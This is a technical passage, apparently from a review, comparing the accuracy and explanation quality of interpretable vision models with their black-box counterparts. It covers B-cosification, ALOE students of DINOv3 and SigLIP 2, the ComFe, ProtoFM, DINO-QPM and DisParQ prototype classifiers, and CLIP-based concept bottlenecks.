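Rescaling a pretrained neuron's weights to length 1, as the B-cos transform does, would discard the lengths that the original network learned. B-cosification keeps the original weights, drops the bias, and adds only the cosine factor:

wᵀx × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1), with B = 2.

The cosine factor changes the neuron's output, but the weights still point in directions that were useful for the original task, so training has a good starting point.

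B-cosification also keeps the activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers. ReLU, the most common, multiplies positive numbers by 1 and negative numbers by 0. GELU, which most transformers use, also multiplies each number by a factor that depends on that number. W(x) can absorb these factors, so the pixel contributions still add up to the class score.

An ordinary image gives each pixel three numbers, (r, g, b), for red, green and blue. A black pixel is (0, 0, 0), so it contributes nothing to W(x)x whatever the weights are. B-cos networks also change this format, using six numbers, (r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b), so that dark pixels can count as evidence and the explanation can show colour. The first layer's weights can be adjusted to match. For example, replacing a weight w on r with w/2 on r and −w/2 on 1−r gives wr − w/2, which differs from the old output, wr, only by a constant.

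After these changes, Arya and colleagues fine-tuned the network on its original task, using labelled images. This was much quicker than starting from random weights. In training curves that Maser and colleagues reproduce, a converted DenseNet-121 took 19 epochs to match the accuracy that a B-cos version trained from scratch reached in 90. A Small vision transformer needed 10 epochs. Converted convolutional networks were often more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, although a ResNet-50 pretrained with a stronger procedure lost accuracy. Transformers pretrained only on ImageNet lost little accuracy.

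Foundation encoders lost far more accuracy. When Maser and colleagues applied B-cosification to the Base sizes of SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.20% to 75.05% for SigLIP 2 and from 84.36% to 73.64% for DINOv3. DINOv3 lost even more on other datasets. On Stanford Cars, which tests recognition of car models, its accuracy fell from 94.48% to 50.90%. Maser and colleagues had fine-tuned the converted DINOv3 with labels, because Arya and colleagues gave no procedure for self-supervised encoders. This training probably pushed the features towards the labelled classes and away from details that other tasks need, such as the shape of a headlight.

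### How ALOE copies an encoder

ALOE trains the converted network without labels to reproduce the original encoder's features. The original encoder, called the teacher, keeps its weights frozen. The student is a B-cos copy with the same width and depth, and it starts from the teacher's weights, converted in much the same way as in B-cosification.

One addition to the student is a convolutional stem, which the teachers don't have. Such stems raised the accuracy of both B-cos and standard transformers trained from scratch, so this one may give the student a small advantage unrelated to interpretability.

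A vision transformer represents an image as a set of tokens, which are feature vectors that each layer updates. Most tokens correspond to patches of the image. Some encoders add a class token, which collects information about the whole image, and DINOv3 also has register tokens, which hold intermediate results. ALOE keeps all of these tokens, so each student token has a counterpart in the teacher.

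Training minimises the difference in direction between the teacher's features and the student's. For each image, Maser and colleagues use the loss

[1 − cos(E_S, E_T)] + Σ_ℓ average over tokens of [1 − cos(h_S, h_T)] + weight penalty.

E_S and E_T are the student's and teacher's final image embeddings. The sum covers three depths ℓ: one third of the way through the network, two thirds, and the end. h_S and h_T are the student's and teacher's vectors for one token at depth ℓ. The weight penalty grows as the overall size of a student layer's weights departs from the teacher's, which stops the weights from growing without limit in long training runs.

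The cosine ignores the magnitude of the vectors, which makes the method easier to apply to different encoders, whose features vary widely in magnitude. For example, if the teacher's vector is (3, 4), a student vector of (6, 8) points the same way and has no loss, while (4, 3) has a cosine of 24/25 and a loss of 0.04. The choice of loss matters only modestly for DINOv3, where four losses gave ImageNet accuracies between 83.5% and 84.0%.

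Matching the intermediate tokens matters much more. In a shorter experiment with SigLIP 2 Base, aligning only the final embedding gave an average accuracy of 75.51% over ten datasets. Also aligning the last layer's tokens raised it to 77.85%, and adding tokens from two thirds of the way through the network raised it to 85.24%. Adding tokens from a third depth gained only 0.18 points, and aligning every layer did slightly worse. A network apparently copies the teacher better when it has to reproduce some of the intermediate steps as well as the result.

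After alignment, the student is frozen and can replace the teacher. Training a linear probe on the student still requires labels, so the ImageNet accuracies below depend on the full labelled training set, even though the conversion does not.

### The gap at each size

Maser and colleagues report different results for the same Base models in their main text and appendix. The differences are small for ALOE but large for B-cosification.

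| Base encoder | B-cosification gap, appendix | B-cosification gap, main text | ALOE gap, appendix | ALOE gap, main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 3.51 | 8.98 | 0.04 | −0.26 |
| SigLIP 2 | 9.15 | 8.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DINOv3 | 10.72 | 5.48 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The paper does not explain the differences, but some may come from the amount of alignment data. According to the introduction, the main-text SigLIP 2 result used about 3 million images, but the methods section gives 15 million for the same table. The main text's CIFAR-100 accuracy of 97.61% is also probably a misprint, because it is ten points too high to fit the average printed beside it. Unless otherwise stated, the figures below come from the appendix, because only the appendix has exact results for every size.

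| Teacher | Approximate parameters | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Relative excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small | 21 million | 78.64% | 77.72% | 0.92 | 4.3% |
| DINOv3 Base | 86 million | 84.36% | 84.04% | 0.32 | 2.0% |
| DINOv3 Large | 300 million | 86.92% | 86.64% | 0.28 | 2.1% |
| SigLIP 2 Base | 86 million | 84.20% | 83.80% | 0.40 | 2.5% |
| SigLIP 2 Large | 300 million | 87.20% | 87.08% | 0.12 | 0.9% |
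| SigLIP 2 so400m | 400 million | 87.89% | 87.76% | 0.13 | 1.1% |
| SigLIP 2 so400m, higher resolution | 400 million | 88.62% | 88.36% | 0.26 | 2.3% |

In the DINOv3 family, the gap shrinks at each step, but the relative excess error stops falling after Base. In the SigLIP 2 family, both measures fall from Base to Large, rise very slightly at so400m, and then double at the higher resolution. This last comparison is slightly uneven because the student takes images 432 pixels wide in 16-pixel patches, while the teacher takes images 384 pixels wide in 14-pixel patches. Both divide the image into a 27 × 27 grid, but the student receives more pixels.

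Most of the later changes are too small to interpret. If exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of the 50,000 validation images, the paired standard error of each gap is about 0.09 points, and the standard error of the difference between two gaps is about 0.13 points. The 0.60-point fall from DINOv3 Small to Base is far larger than this standard error. The 0.28-point fall from SigLIP 2 Base to Large is about two standard errors, the rise at higher resolution is about one, and the remaining changes are negligible.

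The accuracies reported for the released models support this reading. Maser and colleagues published the finished students on Hugging Face, where the *ALOE* page lists accuracies up to 0.19 points higher than those in the appendix. With these figures, the gaps to the appendix's teachers become 0.73, 0.22 and 0.10 points for DINOv3 and 0.33, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.14 points for SigLIP 2. The relative excess error now falls with every increase in parameters, from 3.4% to 0.8% for DINOv3 and from 2.1% to 0.5% for SigLIP 2. It rises only at the higher resolution, to 1.2%. There is therefore good evidence that the gap narrows between 21 million and about 300 million parameters, but the apparent reversals after that could easily be noise in training or measurement.

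Results were similar with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs no training and labels an image by a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar features. On ImageNet, the DINOv3 students trailed by 1.21, 0.88 and 0.38 points, from smallest to largest. Their relative excess errors were 5.2%, 5.0% and 2.5%, so most of the improvement came between Base and Large, where the linear probe showed none. The SigLIP 2 student trailed by 0.23 points at Base and led by 0.11 to 0.14 points at the larger sizes.

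The black boxes in these comparisons are much stronger than those in the from-scratch comparisons. The standard Base transformer in Böhle and colleagues' 90-epoch experiments scored 75.3%, nine points below DINOv3 Base. The converted models also benefit from the black boxes' large-scale pretraining. ALOE's student of a supervised Base transformer from Google scored 81.12%, against 74.4% for the Base B-cos transformer that Böhle and colleagues trained from scratch without a stem. Google's model was trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so part of that difference comes from the extra data.

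The teacher's image resolution also affects the gap. *CanViT* (2026), a paper on a different kind of vision model, reports an ImageNet accuracy of 81.40% for a linear probe on DINOv3 Small with images 512 pixels wide, compared with 78.64% for Maser and colleagues' teacher at 224 pixels. The interpretable student trails the higher figure by 3.7 points instead of 0.9. The student might also improve with larger images, so the 0.9-point gap is a better estimate of the effect of conversion. But a user with enough computing power for larger images has a stronger black-box alternative than the one in the table.

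The series also stops at 400 million parameters, while DINOv3 goes up to 6.7 billion. Linear-probe accuracy for the original models hardly rises over that range, so the percentage-point gap has little room to shrink further. No one has tested whether a B-cos student can copy a teacher that large.

### Zero-shot classification

To test zero-shot classification, Maser and colleagues replaced SigLIP 2's image encoder with the student and left the text encoder unchanged.

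| SigLIP 2 image encoder | Teacher | Student | Accuracy gap (points) | Relative excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 78.07% | 77.20% | 0.87 | 4.0% |
| Large | 82.28% | 81.97% | 0.31 | 1.7% |
| so400m | 82.56% | 82.39% | 0.17 | 1.0% |
| so400m, higher resolution | 83.53% | 83.13% | 0.40 | 2.4% |

At every size, the gap is larger than with a linear probe. A probe learns new weights for the student's features and can compensate for small shifts in them, but the text embeddings are fixed, so any shift in the image embedding directly changes its comparison with them. Both measures fall as the number of parameters rises, and both rise again at the higher resolution. B-cosification scored 61.01% at Base, 17 points below the teacher.

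### How much data the conversion needs

Maser and colleagues aligned SigLIP 2 Base using different numbers of unlabelled images from YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million photographs.

| Alignment images | Student accuracy | Accuracy gap (points) | Relative excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 82.81% | 1.39 | 8.8% |
| 150,000 | 83.33% | 0.87 | 5.5% |
| 1.5 million | 83.46% | 0.74 | 4.7% |
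| 15 million | 83.80% | 0.40 | 2.5% |

With only 15,000 images, the student beats B-cosification by almost eight points. Going from 150,000 to 15 million images adds only half a point, so Maser and colleagues' description of accuracy as nearly flat over that range is fair for someone short of data. But the same increase cuts the gap with the black-box model by more than half, because the gap is already small at 150,000 images.

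With DINOv3 Base, the effect of data was harder to see. In a shorter training run, all four amounts of data gave accuracies between 82.59% and 82.99%. Training for longer raised accuracy to 84.04%, which removed about three quarters of the remaining gap. In that experiment, the length of training mattered more than the number of images. Maser and colleagues ran both series only at Base size, so their results don't show whether larger students need more images or longer training.

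### Tasks where more accuracy is lost

ImageNet includes both broad categories and fairly fine ones, such as dog breeds. The classes in FGVC-Aircraft are aircraft variants that can differ only in fuselage length or number of windows. On FGVC-Aircraft, SigLIP 2's students trail their teachers by 2.41 points at Base, 1.86 at Large, 1.17 at so400m and 2.97 at the higher resolution. The corresponding relative excess errors are 10%, 12%, 7% and 20%, so the results do not clearly improve with size. The DINOv3 students do better, with gaps of 1.86, 0.30 and 0.27 points. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the test has only about 3,300 images and the main text reports much larger gaps for the Base models (5.43 points for SigLIP 2 and 3.14 for DINOv3).

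The gaps are smaller when averaged over all ten classification datasets, which include ImageNet and FGVC-Aircraft, at 0.81, 0.22 and 0.28 points for DINOv3 and 0.41, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.41 for SigLIP 2. The student of the supervised transformer was on average 0.84 points more accurate than its teacher, so copying a teacher does not limit a student to the teacher's accuracy.

Accuracy falls more on tasks that require a prediction for each pixel. Maser and colleagues trained a linear layer on frozen features to predict how far away each part of an indoor scene is. They counted a pixel as correct if the predicted and true depths differed by a factor of less than 1.25. On relative depth, which concerns how near parts of the scene are compared with one another, DINOv3 Base got 96.7% of pixels right and its student got 94.2%. On absolute distance, they got 87.1% and 78.5%. The student made 76% more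 errors than DINOv3 Base on relative depth and about two-thirds more on absolute distance, compared with 2% more on ImageNet.

The student was also worse than the teacher at matching points between two photographs of a scene taken from different angles. On the ScanNet dataset, the teacher placed 35.9% of points within 5 pixels of the correct position and the student 26.5%. Within 20 pixels, the figures were 58.4% and 52.6%. The student's features seem to record where things are, but less precisely than the teacher's.

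Much of this loss came from the training procedure. Hugging Face's *ALOEv2 (multi-resolution DINOv3)* page identifies two problems with the original version. Training had used only images 224 pixels wide, while the pixel-level tests used larger ones. A programming error had also placed each alignment target one block too early. In a 12-block encoder, the student therefore matched blocks 3, 7 and 11 instead of 4, 8 and 12, and nothing directly aligned the final block's tokens. ALOEv2 corrects the error and trains for another 30,000 steps on images of 224, 384 and 480 pixels. According to the page, this brings pixel-level accuracy close to the teacher's at all three DINOv3 sizes and leaves the Base model's ImageNet accuracy about the same, at 83.92%. The B-cos constraint therefore probably caused only a small part of the original loss on pixel-level tasks.

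### Explanations from the converted models

Maser and colleagues tested the explanations with the same kind of image grid that Böhle and colleagues used, scoring the share of positive evidence that falls on the correct image. Each grid has four images, so evidence scattered at random would score 25%. The comparison is with AttnLRP, which had the best localization score of the post-hoc methods they ran on the teachers. AttnLRP passes the class score backwards through a transformer and divides it among the inputs.

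| Encoder | Teacher explained by AttnLRP | Student's own explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small | 52.9% | 79.6% | 26.7 |
| DINOv3 Base | 62.0% | 82.7% | 20.7 |
| DINOv3 Large | 64.7% | 80.7% | 16.0 |
| SigLIP 2 Base | 54.4% | 81.0% | 26.6 |
| SigLIP 2 Large | 48.0% | 78.2% | 30.3 |
| SigLIP 2 so400m | 48.8% | 77.8% | 28.9 |
| SigLIP 2 so400m, higher resolution | 49.0% | 79.2% | 30.2 |

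The students' scores stay between 78% and 83%, so localization changes little as accuracy rises. For DINOv3, their advantage over AttnLRP narrows with size because AttnLRP does better on the larger teachers. With ALOEv2, the students score 75.8% for Small, 87.8% for Base and 84.4% for Large, again with no steady trend. All of these grids use images that the model classifies correctly and confidently, so they don't test explanations of its mistakes, which users may need most.

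Other post-hoc methods also scored higher on localization when applied to the students instead of the teachers, by up to about 30 points, though AttnLRP gained nothing overall. The conversion evidently changes how the network uses the image, not just how the explanation is drawn.

A second test, pixel deletion, checks whether the parts an explanation marks as important affect the prediction. It blanks out 16 × 16-pixel blocks, starting with those ranked highest, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. A faster fall is better. The students' own explanations beat AttnLRP and Integrated Gradients for both DINOv3 Base and SigLIP 2 Base, but LIME did best for SigLIP 2. LIME is a post-hoc method that hides random parts of an image, observes how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results.

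The pixel contributions in W(x)x add up exactly to the class score, but an approximate explanation can still do better on the deletion test because removing a pixel also changes W(x). In the two-layer example used earlier to introduce the B-cos transform, the input (4, 3) with B = 2 gives an output of 3.07, of which the first number contributes 1.76 and the second 1.32. Setting the first number to zero lowers the output by 1.15, but setting the second to zero lowers it by 1.63, even though the second contributes less to the score. LIME estimates the effect of hiding parts of the image directly, which probably helps it on this test. The comparison also involves two networks, since the post-hoc methods explain the teacher and the B-cos maps explain the student. If the student were more sensitive to blank patches, its score would fall faster for that reason alone.

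Maser and colleagues also asked 41 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare explanations for DINOv3 Base. In each of 50 trials, a participant saw an image, the predicted class and explanation maps from two of six methods, then chose the map that better helped them understand the prediction. A statistical model converted these choices into a score β for each method, where method 1 beats method 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(β₁ − β₂)). ALOE scored 0.97 and Integrated Gradients 0.41, which gives ALOE an estimated win rate of 63.5% against Integrated Gradients. Its estimated win rate was 70.2% against AttnLRP and 85.3% against LIME.

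LIME thus came last in the human evaluation, although it did well in the deletion test on SigLIP 2. Participants saw only the maps and the predicted class, so they could judge whether a map looked sensible but could not check whether it reflected how the model made its prediction.

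## Prototype classifiers on frozen features

Prototype classifiers compare parts of an image with learned reference parts called prototypes, and they usually leave the encoder unchanged. They are harder than ALOE to compare fairly with a black box because many of them have millions of trainable parameters that a linear probe lacks, whereas ALOE's teachers and students used the same kind of linear probe.

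### From ProtoPNet to frozen encoders

Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced the design in 2019 with ProtoPNet. Its encoder produces a feature vector for each patch of the image. For each prototype, ProtoPNet finds the most similar patch and records the similarity. A linear layer then scores each class by adding up these similarities, each multiplied by a learned weight. For example, if a prototype of a cardinal's crest has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and a prototype of its wing has a similarity of 0.7 and a weight of 1, together they add 0.9 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 to the score for "cardinal". Each prototype is the feature vector of a patch from a training image, so a user can look at that patch.

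Later models shared prototypes between classes or shortened the explanations, but most still fine-tuned the whole encoder. The usual test is CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. *ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) lists CUB accuracies of 79.2% for ProtoPNet, 85.5% for ProtoPool and 84.3% for the best version of PIP-Net. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports black-box accuracies of 84.5% for ResNet-50 and 88.4% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. PIP-Net is 2.5 points below the black-box model on ResNet-50 and 4.1 points below it on ConvNeXt-Tiny, while ProtoPool, which uses ResNet-50, is 1.0 point above it.

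Prototype classifiers on frozen foundation encoders often score higher than these older models, but much of the improvement comes from the encoder. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) therefore compares its classifier only with others that use the same frozen features. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) refitted PIP-Net on a frozen Base-size DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. A linear classifier on its prototype scores reached 88.9% on CUB, 4.6 points above the best original PIP-Net.

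ProtoQuant was among the first prototype models to work well on ImageNet with a frozen encoder. It trailed its black-box counterpart by 3.0 points with ResNet-50 (77.9% against 80.9%), 0.6 with a Base vision transformer and 1.3 with ConvNeXt-Large. These encoders differ in design as well as size, so the results don't show a trend with scale. On CUB, shortening explanations to the ten most heavily weighted prototypes for each class cut accuracy from 87.8% to 67.2%, although further training raised it to 86.1%.

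### How ComFe scores an image

ComFe ("Component Features") is more useful for studying scale because Mannix and colleagues tested it on three sizes of DINOv2. Its image prototypes describe the parts of a single photograph, while its class prototypes are learned reference vectors that stay the same for every photograph.

The frozen encoder first turns the image into a few hundred patch embeddings, z₁, z₂ and so on. A small transformer then reads all of them and produces five image prototypes, p₁ to p₅. On bird photographs, one of these usually covers the head, another the wings and tail, and a third the body, while the other two cover the background. ComFe calculates how strongly patch i belongs to image prototype j:

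a(i, j) = softmax over j of [cos(z_i, p_j) / 0.1].

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger numbers getting larger shares.

Next, ComFe compares each image prototype with all the class prototypes, of which every class has three. Leaving out a small smoothing term, the share of image prototype j that goes to class c is

b(j, c) = sum, over the prototypes c_l of class c, of softmax over l of [cos(p_j, c_l) / 0.02].

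Dividing the cosines by 0.02 magnifies small differences between them. If an image prototype has a cosine of 0.50 with one class prototype and 0.45 with another, the first gets about 12 times (e^2.5) the share of the second.

Half of all the class prototypes belong to an extra background class. During training, every image counts as containing both its labelled class and the background, so parts that don't help to identify the object can go to the background class. The final score for class c is that of its best patch:

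score(c) = maximum over i of Σ_j a(i, j) × b(j, c).

For example, suppose a patch belongs 90% to the wing prototype and 10% to a prototype for the branch behind it. If the wing prototype gives "cardinal" a share of 0.8 and the branch prototype gives it 0.01, the patch's score for "cardinal" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.721. The image gets the same score if no other patch scores higher.

A user can see which patches supported the class and which training images contain the most similar parts. But the encoder and the transformer that produces the image prototypes remain opaque. DINOv2's patch embeddings also carry information from elsewhere in the image. When Mannix and colleagues clustered the patches of two food photographs, a white plate holding churros and a white plate holding a burger fell into different clusters. A highlighted patch of plate could therefore count as evidence for churros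 because of what is next to it.

### ComFe against a linear head

The table compares ComFe with published results for a linear head on the same frozen encoders. ImageNet-V2 is a newer, somewhat harder set of test images for the ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ResNets often misclassify.

| Test | DINOv2 encoder | Linear head | ComFe | Accuracy gap (points) | Relative excess error |
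|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Small | 81.1% | 83.0% | −1.9 | −10% |
| ImageNet | Base | 84.5% | 85.6% | −1.1 | −7% |
| ImageNet | Large | 86.3% | 86.7% | −0.4 | −3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Small | 70.9% | 73.4% | −2.5 | −9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Base | 75.1% | 77.3% | −2.2 | −9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | Large | 78.0% | 78.7% | −0.7 | −3% |
| ImageNet-A | Small | 18.9% | 26.4% | −7.5 | −9% |
| ImageNet-A | Base | 37.3% | 43.2% | −5.9 | −9% |
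| ImageNet-A | Large | 52.0% | 55.0% | −3.0 | −6% |
| CUB | Small | 88.1% | 87.6% | 0.5 | 4% |
| CUB | Base | 89.6% | 88.3% | 1.3 | 13% |
| CUB | Large | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.3 | 14% |

ComFe's lead on all three ImageNet tests narrows as the encoder grows. The relative excess error also moves towards zero, so falling error rates don't fully explain the narrowing. The 1.5-point change on ImageNet is more than four times its unpaired standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On CUB, ComFe trails at every size, and its deficit rises from 0.5 to 1.3 points. That rise is only about one standard error on CUB's 5,794 test images, so it is weak evidence that the gap widens.

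Results on other datasets are similar. From Small to Large, ComFe's lead falls from 3.0 to 0.3 points on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, and from 9.5 to 3.5 on Stanford Cars. ComFe trails by less than a point on pets and flowers at every size.

### Why ComFe's lead narrows

One possible explanation is that larger encoders already separate the classes well enough for a linear head, so a more elaborate head adds less. The ImageNet results fit this explanation, since the linear head gains 5.2 points from the Small to the Large encoder and ComFe gains 3.7.

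Results on two other test sets fit this explanation less well. On ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the ImageNet classes, ComFe leads the linear head by 4.1 points at Small, 4.2 at Base and 0.2 at Large. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, it leads by 4.6, 4.6 and 0.9. The linear head's accuracy on Sketch rises by about 9 points from Small to Base and again from Base to Large, so if better linear separation were the whole explanation, ComFe's lead should have started to shrink at Base.

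Without register tokens, large DINOv2 models produce some patches with abnormally large feature vectors, which may disrupt ComFe because it relies on patches. Adding registers to the Large encoder raised ComFe's accuracy from 86.7% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 89.2% to 90.0% on CUB, but registers made almost no difference with the Small encoder. ComFe with registers would lead the linear head in the table by 0.9 points on ImageNet and trail it by 0.5 on CUB. Registers might improve the linear head too, but Mannix and colleagues don't report its accuracy with them.

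The comparison may also favour ComFe because its head is much larger than a linear one. ComFe's head has 8 million parameters at Small, 32 million at Base and 57 million at Large. A linear head that reads only the class token needs about 0.4 million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes at Small and 1 million at Large. ComFe's head is 38% of the encoder's size at Small, 37% at Base and 19% at Large, so a falling advantage in capacity could contribute to the narrowing.

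Mannix and colleagues varied the depth of ComFe's transformer, but only with the Small encoder. On Stanford Cars, accuracy was 90.3% with one layer, 91.1% with two and 91.2% with six, compared with 81.6% for the linear head. On FGVC-Aircraft, it rose from 75.3% with one layer to 77.9% with six, and on pets it hardly changed. Extra depth evidently isn't the main source of ComFe's lead over the linear head. But even the one-layer version is a trained, non-linear head, so the experiment doesn't show how ComFe would do without that advantage.

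ComFe's head also reads every patch separately. The linear head may have some patch information too. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) points out that DINOv2's published evaluation could combine the class token with an average of the patches. Averaged patches alone are less useful to a linear classifier than the class token. On PartImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with labelled object parts, Pardyl and colleagues got 85.7% from the average of the patches and 89.3% from the class token. ComFe's advantage therefore probably comes from how its transformer combines the patches, rather than from access to them.

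The prototypes themselves seem to add little accuracy. With one prototype per class instead of three, ComFe still scored 91.0% on Stanford Cars. Without background prototypes, it scored 82.6% on ImageNet with the Small model, still 1.5 points above the linear head. *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026) found a similar result in a system that combines image features from DINOv2's largest model with a trained prototype head. Replacing the real prototypes with random ones, or assigning them to the wrong classes, changed the accuracy gain by at most 0.5 points.

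A better black-box baseline for ComFe would be a transformer head of the same size that uses the same patches but has no prototypes, but Mannix and colleagues didn't train one. Such a head might well be more accurate than ComFe. If so, the prototype constraint reduces accuracy, and the comparison with a linear head doesn't show the loss. Until someone runs this experiment at several encoder sizes, ComFe's narrowing lead is weak evidence about whether any such loss grows or shrinks with scale.

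### ProtoFM and a much smaller head

*Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) describes ProtoFM, whose head has only 1.3 million parameters. It compares each patch with up to 300 prototypes shared by all classes, averages the strongest matches for each prototype, and adds up these averages with non-negative weights. After training, about 75 prototypes remain in use on CUB and on Stanford Cars, and a typical prediction relies on six or seven.

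On a frozen DINOv2 Base, ProtoFM scored 86.3% on CUB birds and 92.4% on Stanford Cars, compared with 88.3% and 92.6% for ComFe, whose head is 25 times larger. ProtoFM also trailed the published linear probe by 1.1 points on pets. On chest X-rays, with an encoder trained on medical images, it scored an AUROC of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia, compared with 0.884 for a linear probe.

Turbé and colleagues tested the explanations on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed one at a time to see how the prediction changes. ProtoFM's average explanation score was 0.92 out of 1, ahead of ProtoViT at 0.86 and PIP-Net at 0.64. ProtoFM scored 0.65 on whether a prototype keeps referring to the same body part, while PIP-Net scored 1.00. But PIP-Net scored zero on whether its explanations picked out the parts that distinguish one class from another, so consistent prototypes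 can still explain a decision poorly.

### DINO-QPM and five features per class

DINO-QPM keeps the final decision even simpler. It passes each patch through a four-layer network, which produces 512 features, and averages each feature over the image. An optimisation procedure then selects 50 of these features and assigns exactly five to each class. A class's score is the unweighted sum of its five features. Two similar blackbird classes might share four features and differ only in the fifth, which responds to the beak. These are learned features rather than stored prototypes, but they explain a prediction in much the same way, by highlighting a few parts of the image.

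With DINOv2 Base, DINO-QPM scored 88.3% on CUB and 94.0% on Stanford Cars, while Zimmermann and colleagues' own linear probe scored 87.9% and 91.7%. Their dense version of DINO-QPM, which kept all 512 features, scored 78.1% and 92.9%. It is a weak black-box baseline because it lacked the sparse model's second round of training and its penalties on scattered activity, and those penalties raised accuracy considerably. Its lower scores are therefore limited evidence that sparsity improves accuracy.

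Zimmermann and colleagues tested the explanations by measuring how much of the highlighted area fell on the bird. The share was 95.0% for DINO-QPM and 42.6% for a post-hoc explanation of the linear probe. This test only checks whether an explanation looks sensible, so an unfaithful one can still score well. A variant of DINO-QPM that classified from the class token scored 99.2%, even though its highlighted patches had no direct connection to the class score.

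DINO-QPM's accuracy on CUB rose from 83.4% with the Small encoder to 88.3% with Base, then fell to 86.5% with Large. It trails the published linear probes by 4.7, 1.3 and 4.0 points respectively, although Zimmermann and colleagues' own probe at Small was about as accurate as DINO-QPM. They suggest that the Large encoder's patches contain too little information about the image as a whole. The cosine similarity between the average patch and the class token was 0.02 at Large and 0.44 at Base. ComFe reached 90.0% with a Large encoder that also had registers, so the patches do contain the information needed to recognise the birds. ComFe's transformer can combine patches before classifying them, while DINO-QPM processes each patch separately until it averages them at the end.

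### Different probes on the same encoder

The linear probe is meant to be the common baseline in these comparisons, but its accuracy varies considerably between papers. For DINOv2 Base, the published probe scores 88.2% on Stanford Cars, Zimmermann and colleagues' probe 91.7%, and Pardyl and colleagues' probe 93.2%. On CUB, the same three probes score 89.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute their lower CUB result to the published DINOv2 evaluation using up to four layers, but that can't explain why their probe beats the published one on Stanford Cars. Differences in training and the use of registers may also contribute.

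| Dataset | Interpretable model | Accuracy | Gap to published probe | Gap to Zimmermann and colleagues' probe | Gap to Pardyl and colleagues' probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ComFe | 88.3% | 1.3 | −0.4 | 2.1 |
| CUB | ProtoFM | 86.3% | 3.3 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| CUB | DINO-QPM | 88.3% | 1.3 | −0.4 | 2.1 |
| Stanford Cars | ComFe | 92.6% | −4.4 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Stanford Cars | ProtoFM | 92.4% | −4.2 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
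| Stanford Cars | DINO-QPM | 94.0% | −5.8 | −2.3 | −0.8 |

On Stanford Cars, ComFe and ProtoFM beat the published probe by more than four points but trail the strongest probe slightly. DINO-QPM beats the strongest probe by 0.8 points, about two unpaired standard errors. On CUB, all three models trail the strongest probe, and DINO-QPM's reported win over a linear probe depends on comparing it with the probe from its own paper. The choice of probe can change which model appears to win. It matters less for ComFe on ImageNet, where Pardyl and colleagues' probe scored 83.4%, below the published 84.5%.

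### DisParQ and DINOv3

DisParQ is a newer model that Pardyl and colleagues tested on several encoders, including DINOv3. It holds 1,024 prototypes, selects at most 16 for each image and assigns every location to one of them. It also gives each selected part a code for its appearance, such as the type of wheel. A transformer decoder uses the parts, their locations and their codes to approximate the encoder's summary of the image. The linear classifier takes this approximation as input, so the interpretable model and the black box have the same kind of final layer.

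With DINOv2 Base, DisParQ scored 83.2% on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the ordinary probe, for a relative excess error of about 1%. In a separate experiment, removing the appearance codes lowered accuracy by 12.2 points. Each code combines 16 choices from 64 options, which allows far more appearances than anyone could name. A user can see which parts the model found, but much of the information that separates the classes is in the codes, which are harder to read.

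On PartImageNet, DisParQ trailed a linear probe on the same encoder by 0.1 points with DINOv2, 0.2 with SigLIP 2, 1.4 with CLIP and 1.9 with DINOv3. Pardyl and colleagues ran each encoder only once, and the validation set has just 1,206 images, so each gap has an unpaired standard error of about 1.3 points. The larger gap with DINOv3 could be due to chance, or to the method having been developed mainly on DINOv2. All of the encoders were Base models, so the experiment does not test whether the gap changes with the size of DINOv3.

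## Concept bottlenecks built on CLIP embeddings

The prototypes and learned features in the previous classifiers have no names, so a user has to guess what the highlighted patches have in common. A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts instead, such as "orange beak" or "webbed feet", and predicts the class from an image's scores on them alone. Most recent versions build on a frozen CLIP encoder, so the natural black box to compare them with is a linear probe on the same encoder.

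### From hand-labelled concepts to CLIP

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Their concept layer learns from images that people have labelled with concepts, and a linear classifier then combines the concept scores:

score(class y) = b(y) + Σ_j w(y, j) × s_j.

Here s_j is the image's score for concept j, w(y, j) is the weight of that concept for class y, and b(y) is a constant. Suppose a photograph scores 0.8 for "orange beak", 0.5 for "webbed feet" and 0.4 for "striped wings", and the weights for "puffin" are 3, 1 and −2. With a constant of zero, the puffin score is 2.4 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 2.1. If a user sees that the wings have no stripes, they can set the "striped wings" score to zero, which raises the puffin score to 2.9.

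Labelling every training image with dozens of concepts is expensive, and the hand-labelled design also lost accuracy. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) lists the design's accuracy as 65.1% on the CUB bird photographs with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, 7.0 points below the 72.1% of a linear probe.

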